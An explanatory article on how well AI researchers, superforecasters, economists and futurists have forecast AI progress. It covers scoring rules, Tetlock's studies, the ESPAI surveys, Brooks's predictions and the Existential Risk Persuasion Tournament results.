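# Which professions have forecast AI progress and its effects well: the records of AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and futurists

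## How can past forecasts about AI be judged?

AI forecasting means predicting how artificial intelligence will develop and how it will affect the world. For most of the field's history, people made these predictions informally, in speeches, essays and interviews, and hardly anyone checked them later. Since 2016, researchers have also run large surveys and forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions with specific dates and the organisers later compare the answers with events. Governments and companies use such predictions to plan, so it matters whose have tended to come true. Most of the predictions come from AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and futurists.

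### Who the forecasters are

AI researchers are computer scientists who work on AI, but survey organisers decide who qualifies, usually by looking at who has published at the leading AI conferences. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series begun in 2016, uses this method. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, separates computer scientists from people in industry in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in June 2025. It recruited 76 computer scientists, a little over half of them professors, and 76 people from industry, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. An OpenAI scientist who has published several conference papers could therefore count as an AI researcher in ESPAI and as "industry" in LEAP. The panel also has 68 economists, 54 of them professors, and 119 people who work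 on AI policy.

Superforecasters are generalists who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and the economy. Of the four labels, only "superforecaster" requires a record of accurate forecasts. LEAP includes 60 superforecasters. Tournament organisers often compare them with "domain experts", whom they choose for knowledge of the subject rather than past accuracy.

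"Futurist" is the loosest label. It covers writers who publish broad, long-range pictures of the future, including people who write scenarios that put dates on AI developments, and no conference or examination determines who counts as one. The label also overlaps with the others. When the magazine Cato Unbound ran a debate on expert prediction around an essay by Gardner and Tetlock (2011), *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, the editors introduced one participant, Robin Hanson, as an "economist and futurologist". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had earlier written a long review of the research on superforecasters, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). A result about "economists" or "futurists" therefore describes the particular people who were given that label.

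The groups also tend to answer different questions. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by some date, such as reach a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). An impact forecast predicts how AI will affect jobs, wages, productivity or growth. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) place a third stage between these, when people build the capability into widely used products. They note that computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software may spread much faster,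 but the two kinds of forecast still need to be judged separately.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, which means that someone uses a rule fixed in advance to decide what happened. The question therefore has to be specific, such as "Will an AI system score above 90% on this test by the end of 2025?" rather than "Will machines become truly intelligent?"

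Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that an AI system will win a certain competition by a certain date. One says 5%, the other says 20%, and an AI system wins by that date. Both thought a win unlikely, so they tie on a count of hits and misses. But the 5% forecast was further off, and two standard scores measure the difference.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 5% scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 and a forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

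| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log score, event happens | Log score, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |

The two scores differ most when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out wrong. If the first forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the Brier score would have worsened from 0.90 to about 1.00, and the log score from −3.0 to −6.9. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, so the log score is better suited to anyone who thinks confident mistakes are the dangerous ones.

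Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters score best, on average, when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* and states *q* can expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

One surprise doesn't show that 5% was a foolish forecast. Over many similar questions, a person who always says 5% gets a better Brier score than a person who always says 20%, as long as fewer than one in eight of the events happen. For the log score, the threshold is about one in nine. A single event isn't enough to tell whether the true rate is above or below these thresholds.

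That is why calibration matters. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professions studied. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a person can look perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to coin flips. A useful forecaster must also discriminate, giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

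Published Brier scores can be hard to compare because the score comes in two versions. The original adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which makes the score on a yes-or-no question twice as high as in the other version. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 on the original and 0.25 on the other. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as this sum, but its worked example gives 0.16 when the sum is 0.32.

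### Compared with what?

A forecaster's score means little unless we know roughly how hard the questions were. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives two example questions from mid-October: whether Scotland would declare independence by the end of the month, and whether Vladimir Putin would be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Anyone who answers only easy questions like the first will appear very skilled.

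The fairest way to compare forecasters is to have everyone answer the same questions. The next best is to compare each forecast with a baseline, a forecast that takes no skill, such as a random guess, "no change" or "the trend continues". Many experts have failed to beat baselines like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the individual participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did not beat "no change" or "the trend continues".

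The fair baseline for judging a forecast depends on its subject. For AI capabilities, "no change" is almost too easy to beat. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and by 2023 its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Capability forecasters should instead be judged on whether they improve on the existing trend. Employment and economic growth change slowly, so "no change in the trend" is a hard baseline to beat for those subjects.

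A baseline can also change how a forecast should be interpreted. The median expert in the first rounds of LEAP predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030. Extending the existing trend gave growth of 6.8%, so the median expert was predicting a sizeable shortfall despite expecting employment to grow.

### Ways to misread a record

Most arguments about whether anyone can forecast the distant future rest on anecdotes. Muehlhauser writes that people usually defend long-range forecasting by listing a few old predictions that look prescient, or dismiss it by listing a few that failed badly, without saying how many predictions they chose from. If a hundred authors each name a different year for some breakthrough, one of them may well be exactly right, and people will remember that one. A track record has to include everything the person or group predicted,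 which is the main reason to trust surveys and tournaments over collections of quotations.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to judge. Muehlhauser examined a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It's hard to say even now whether that was wrong, because it's unclear how many services count as "many" or whether a chess computer has a high IQ. Words for probability are just as vague. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean something better. And when a forecaster gives no probability at all, there is no way to grade the result, because whether being right half the time is a good record depends on whether the forecaster claimed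 50% confidence or 90%.

Even precise, numerical forecasts can give a misleading picture of a forecaster's skill if they all depend on the same thing. The XPT's AI questions included scores on three separate tests of language models, and a participant who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to miss on all three, which is closer to one mistake than to three. By a statistical rule of thumb, if the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two independent ones. AI has moved quickly for several years, so a group that tends to expect fast progress will have made many successful forecasts, but they may all come from a single correct guess.

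People most want to know about 2040 or 2100, but most of the questions that have resolved looked only a few months or years ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. Once 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, with accurate forecasters on every side of the long-run debate.

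The last problem is specific to capability forecasts, which often rely on benchmarks that stop being informative. According to the RAND study, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. This happened to MMLU soon after GPT-4. Researchers then move to a harder test. By the time a forecast about the old one can be checked, nobody may be publishing scores on it, or forecasters who expected fast progress may get the same credit as those who expected steady progress. A high score can also overstate ability if the test problems have leaked into the training data. Muehlhauser met a milder version of the missing-data problem with much older forecasts. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. The researchers he commissioned to check it had to do some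 guesswork because the two sources they found gave figures for some years but not for 2000.

### Tetlock's experts and the first superforecasters

The practice of scoring experts' predictions owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he began collecting predictions that he could check later. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

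Tetlock's 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and he questioned them both inside and outside their own fields. Each question offered three outcomes, and the expert spread ten points among them (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). One question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and another was whether growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. WNYC's radio report *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts the three probabilities for each question separately.

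The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Specialists struggled to outdo intelligent outsiders, even in the specialists' own fields. Style of thinking affected accuracy more than credentials or politics did. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea everywhere and speak with great confidence "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many sources and qualify their predictions "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and sometimes beat the simple rule as well.

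Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) state in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that Tetlock's study did not show experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although popular accounts often say it did. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also thinks the experts were judged too harshly. Random guessing had some help in the comparison, because the possible outcomes had already been divided into three sensible options. The experts answered alone and anonymously, with no prize for being right.

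The same 2023 paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, also covers a few questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of up to 25 years, which he could score by 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists had a discrimination score of 0.97 and generalists 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the specialists' advantage grew as the horizon lengthened. The samples were small and the questions fairly easy, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the results mean that subject knowledge can improve forecasts over decades on some topics and make no difference on others, and nobody can say in advance which sort of topic AI is.

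Superforecasters came out of a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers gave probabilities on about 500 questions and could revise them as news came in. In the first two years, its best method of combining their answers beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, apparently measured as a reduction in Brier score.

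Each year the project took its most accurate 2% of volunteers, named them superforecasters and put them in small teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that selection used a single measure, a person's rank at the end of a season of about nine months and more than a hundred questions. Some of those people must have been lucky, but according to Kokotajlo, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. If their rank had depended only on luck, they would have fallen back towards the average. On the doubled version of the Brier scale, where random guessing would have scored 0.53, the best individual in the second year scored 0.14. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead.

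The skill is real, but the tournament tested it on particular kinds of question. They concerned things like the price of Brent crude, leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe, clashes in the East China Sea, and whether Greece would leave the euro. Hardly any were about AI. Most forecasts looked between one and six months ahead, and the organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A question about whether AI will do something unprecedented in four years' time, to which a careful person might say 3%, differs from these in subject, time span and probability.

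AI researchers had no comparable record when the surveys began. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first ESPAI paper, discusses whether AI experts can foresee AI progress and cites Tetlock's work on political experts as a reason for doubt. It argues that single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, but that progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several parts of AI had been surprisingly regular, and people who know the field could use that regularity to make forecasts. The respondents also expected many of the survey's milestones within the following decade, soon enough for others to check the forecasts.

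## How have AI researchers' predictions about AI turned out?

### The early predictions

In November 1957 the social scientist Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that he and the computer scientist Allen Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon and Newell published these predictions in 1958 in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They had some grounds for confidence, because their program, the Logic Theorist, had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on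 the foundations of mathematics.

None of Simon and Newell's predictions came true within ten years. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Both took nearly four times as long as predicted. The prediction about music is too vague to put a date on. Psychologists use computer models, but most of their theories still aren't programs.

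Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That prediction was wrong by any usual definition of a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, which was also wrong. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the textbook is better evidence of what he predicted.

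The best-known critic of these forecasts was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who set out his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus thought the early programs had succeeded because their problems could be stated completely in symbols and rules. Researchers assumed that the same methods would produce the rest of intelligence. Dreyfus compared the early results to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. People don't seem to work through rules when they understand an ambiguous sentence or notice what matters in a chess position. They rely on bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which Dreyfus thought nobody could write down in full.

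Dreyfus predicted the timing of AI progress better than the people building the machines. As he expected, rule-based programs got stuck on ordinary language and common sense for decades. His reasons were only partly right. The systems that eventually learned to translate and write did so from examples, which fits his complaint about hand-written rules, but they did it without the body he thought essential. He was also too scornful of chess programs, and in 1967, two years after mocking the ones of the day, he lost a game to one.

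These stories are also a poor sample, because the typical AI researcher of the time was much more cautious. People remember Minsky's line in *Life*, or Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years, because they were so bold and so wrong. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Almost all thought human-level machines were at least twenty years away, and they split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty.

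### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 public statements about the future of AI, made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year. More than a third of these predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. They found no support for another popular theory, that people tend to predict AI will arrive around the time they reach old age.

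Their most quoted result, that experts' dates looked much like non-experts' dates, rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the research project that runs the ESPAI surveys, pointed out that the dataset had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person had reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who reasoned from a model of computer hardware could therefore have been counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on a professor's opinion as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations, researchers working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and futurists were about as optimistic as the general AI researchers.

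The original finding still circulates. *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a BreezyScroll news item about the 2023 ESPAI survey, says that AI experts predict no better than the public and cites a 2012 study, presumably this one.

The 15-to-25-year pattern doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it is affected by who chose to publish a prediction. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to publish a date. Surveys partly reduce this problem by asking researchers who might never have volunteered an answer.

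### What the surveys ask

The first ESPAI survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six publication venues. About one in six of the people contacted replied. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a fourth survey, which took place in December 2024. Its results came out in September 2026.

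Low response rates raise the worry that mostly enthusiasts answered. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up the public profiles of several hundred people who hadn't replied. Industry researchers and highly cited researchers were less likely to take part, but neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI. Nor were most respondents enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when it would arrive. The sample is therefore fairly representative of the field, but most of the forecasts come from people who had never worked on the question.

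The 2023 survey covered 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay for a high-school class, and asked each respondent when four of them would become feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This makes the answers hard to score, because a task such as playing new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best humans may be feasible for years before any leading laboratory tries it.

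For each task, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probabilities. The researchers then drew a smooth curve through each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, and averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the task being feasible by year *t*, the pooled probability is the plain average:

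*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would give. If a fifth of respondents think a task is practically impossible, the other four-fifths must average 62.5% before the overall average reaches 50%, so the sceptics push the headline date later. A tenth of respondents who feel nearly certain are enough to bring the average to 10%. Early dates for a 10% chance can therefore reflect a confident minority, even if no respondent puts the chance at 10%.

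### Two questions, seventy years apart

The surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. A different group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, or "full automation of labor". These are the years in which the pooled forecasts reached 10% and 50%:

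| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, or very nearly. Yet in the 2023 survey, the date researchers forecast for machines doing every occupation was 69 years after the date they forecast for machines doing every task. Respondents also gave later dates for a 50% chance of fully automating the work of surgeons, and of AI researchers, than for machines outperforming people at every task.

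Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires employers to adopt the technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for four specific jobs and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations.

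The form of the answer also made a large difference. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put the same chance on 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. A third method was to ask researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered during their time in it, then extend that rate in a straight line. This gave a median estimate of 19 years.

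The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "full of contradictions" and criticised the "every task" wording. A single task that is hard to automate can hold the date back for decades, even after machines have taken over most valuable work. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the organisers found the sensitivity to wording themselves, report it openly, and keep every version of the question so that the surveys stay comparable. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether to plan for 2047 or 2116. Grace and colleagues accept that such large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of any single answer.

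AI researchers' expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years in 2023. That is a drop of 21 years in seven, so they have not simply kept predicting that human-level AI is about twenty years away. About 13 of those 21 years came off in the last 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT. Earlier, some researchers' forecasts had moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers in 2019, the year before GPT-3 appeared, and went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016. The pooled date from these repeat respondents had slipped from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

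A forecaster who moves a date by 13 years in 14 months has learned something, but the change also shows that the earlier date had little basis. ChatGPT was a striking product, but it built on research that many respondents to the 2022 survey must already have known about.

### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but the dates forecast for many of the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey have passed. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked them in March 2023. By his count, the respondents had expected nine of the milestones by then, and ten had happened. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. To test whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, he lengthened and shortened all their waiting times by a factor of 1.5. Both changes made the score worse, to 0.26 for the later dates and 0.27 for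 the earlier ones. Levermore posted the same analysis elsewhere with slightly different figures, 0.21 for the actual forecasts and 0.26 and 0.29 for the alternatives, but the actual forecasts still scored best.

The researchers therefore beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Their result looks less impressive beside that of a hypothetical forecaster who knew that ten of the 2016 survey's 32 narrow tasks would happen, but not which ten. That forecaster could have given each task a 31% chance and scored 0.21. The AI researchers didn't know the total in advance, so getting the overall pace right was an achievement, but they were not much good at predicting which tasks would come first.

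Levermore published the check on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it does not take that model into account. The table shows some of the dates by which the 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone, and what has happened since.

| Task | Even odds, 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
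| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Missed; robots were still folding slowly in 2024 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs from a description and examples | About 2024 | Language models could do this by 2021 |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks in high school | About 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | About 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper; the best human had scored 90 |

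The researchers' forecasts for poker, programming and essays were right to within about three years. They were too optimistic about laundry, which requires a machine to handle soft objects, and far too pessimistic about competition mathematics. They expected the Putnam milestone to take 34 years, but it took a little over nine. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too optimistic by about the same factor.

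AI has also done the tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 earlier than forecast. Respondents gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a complete payment-processing website by 2028, and the same odds that it would be able to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for some purpose) without human help. By 2026 coding agents were doing both. Respondents also gave AI an even chance of finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software within ten years, and it did so in less than two. In August 2025 the automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence department research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11.

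The surveys also give reason to doubt how closely AI researchers follow their own field. The organisers kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those that they thought AI could already do. In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, the pooled forecast still put AI writing simple Python programs and good history essays in the future. This is partly due to the method, which averages curves that start at the survey date and so can't give a 50% date in the past. Comparisons between surveys can also mislead, because if AI can already do a task and people still answer with a number of years from now, the forecast date moves later with every survey. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, which doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

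### The mathematics forecast

The largest known miss in the surveys is in research mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question about when an AI system, given a list of famous unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one without further human input. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before that.

The December 2024 survey asked researchers again when AI would solve a Millennium problem, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

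A median forecast allows for an earlier date. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, and the same chance each year until it happens, there is about a 4% chance that it happens in the first 21 months. Real answers need not follow that pattern, and many people would have put less weight on the first two years. Giving a 4% chance to an event that then happens earns a log score of about −3.2. One such surprise could be bad luck, but the respondents' other forecasts about mathematics also look too late. In 2016, they gave a 50% chance that AI would routinely produce theorems fit for the top journals by about 2060. A single wrong belief about how machines would learn to reason could explain all of these misses.

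Hardly anyone else expected it either. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in early 2025 that the field was moving fast, gave a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He says he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The LEAP panel's median expert was closer than the conference authors, although the question was easier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

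AI researchers were good at forecasting tasks that AI systems were already starting to do, but bad at forecasting tasks that seemed to need something fundamentally different. In the 1950s, the pioneers assumed that machines that could prove simple theorems would soon prove important ones, and they were decades too early. Later researchers thought mathematical research would need much more than the methods they had, so they predicted it decades too late.

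### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Survey averages obscure a profession's most consistent sceptics. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept a public record of his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a dated list covering self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. He predicted that most of the developments on the list would happen no earlier than a certain year, that some would happen by a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime.

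Brooks's caution about robots has held up well. He wrote that robot hands with real dexterity would not be generally available before 2030, and that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not exist even as a laboratory demonstration before 2026. His forecast for self-driving cars was also much more accurate than the industry's. General Motors was then planning a driverless taxi fleet for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Brooks thought driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, and at the end of 2025 they were operating in only a handful.

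However, Brooks underestimated progress on one important point, driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. By 2024 anyone in San Francisco could order such a ride from Waymo, Google's sister company. Brooks has correctly stressed that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, but passengers were still getting the service eight years before his earliest date.

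He was nearly right about language. He expected a laboratory to demonstrate, no earlier than 2023, a conversational program that could keep track of a long context without falling into obvious patterns, and he expected a product around 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later. He also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). He later counted large language models as a success for this prediction, which is generous because they are a product of deep learning.

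The form of Brooks's predictions may also make his record look better than it is. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before 2030, so someone who gave 2100 as the earliest date for everything could have a perfect score for many years. Brooks gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score or compared properly with those of the survey respondents. His dates are still more useful than answering 2100 every time, because many were near enough for events to prove them wrong and he set them against specific promises companies were making at the time.

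## Did superforecasters beat AI specialists on AI questions?

The surveys of AI researchers included no skilled generalists to compare them with, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions over the same months in 2022. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, could score their answers to 38 of the questions. The specialists did better on the main AI questions, although both groups expected much less progress than there was. The two groups tied over all 38 questions.

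### Who took part, and how

The tournament had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as listed in the Institute's main report. Hadshar (2023) instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, both in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and in a companion piece on AI risk. But a table in the companion piece has 88 superforecasters answering a single question, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

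Most of those experts did not work on AI. Some specialised in nuclear weapons or biological threats, and others in catastrophic risks generally. About 30 were AI experts, judging by how many answered the questions about AI risk. Only nine of them answered one question about when advanced AI would arrive, and five answered another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically working on these risks in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The AI group may therefore have included people who study the dangers of AI as well as people who build it, so it isn't the same population as the conference authors in ESPAI.

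Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in online teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts. Next, they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued again and revised their forecasts. Finally, each mixed team read another team's written arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

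The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve soon. Questions about dates after 2030 would take too long to resolve, so for those they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest got the best scores. Participants could also win prizes for well-argued written explanations.

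Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which may or may not go with predicting events well. Superforecasters scored better than experts on this measure, but Hadshar points out that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community, and many of them have discussed forecasts with each other for years. This problem doesn't affect the 38 scored questions, which the Institute could check against events.

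### Four AI results

The Institute reported the groups' forecasts for four AI results. Three were scores on benchmarks for language models: MMLU, the test of general knowledge; MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, where AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

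| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the probability of scoring at least as high as the actual score, since 43.5% would be too high for one exact number.

The experts gave all four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If we treat the results as yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Their average log scores are −1.55 and −2.60. Answering 50% to every question would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, which is much better than either group's.

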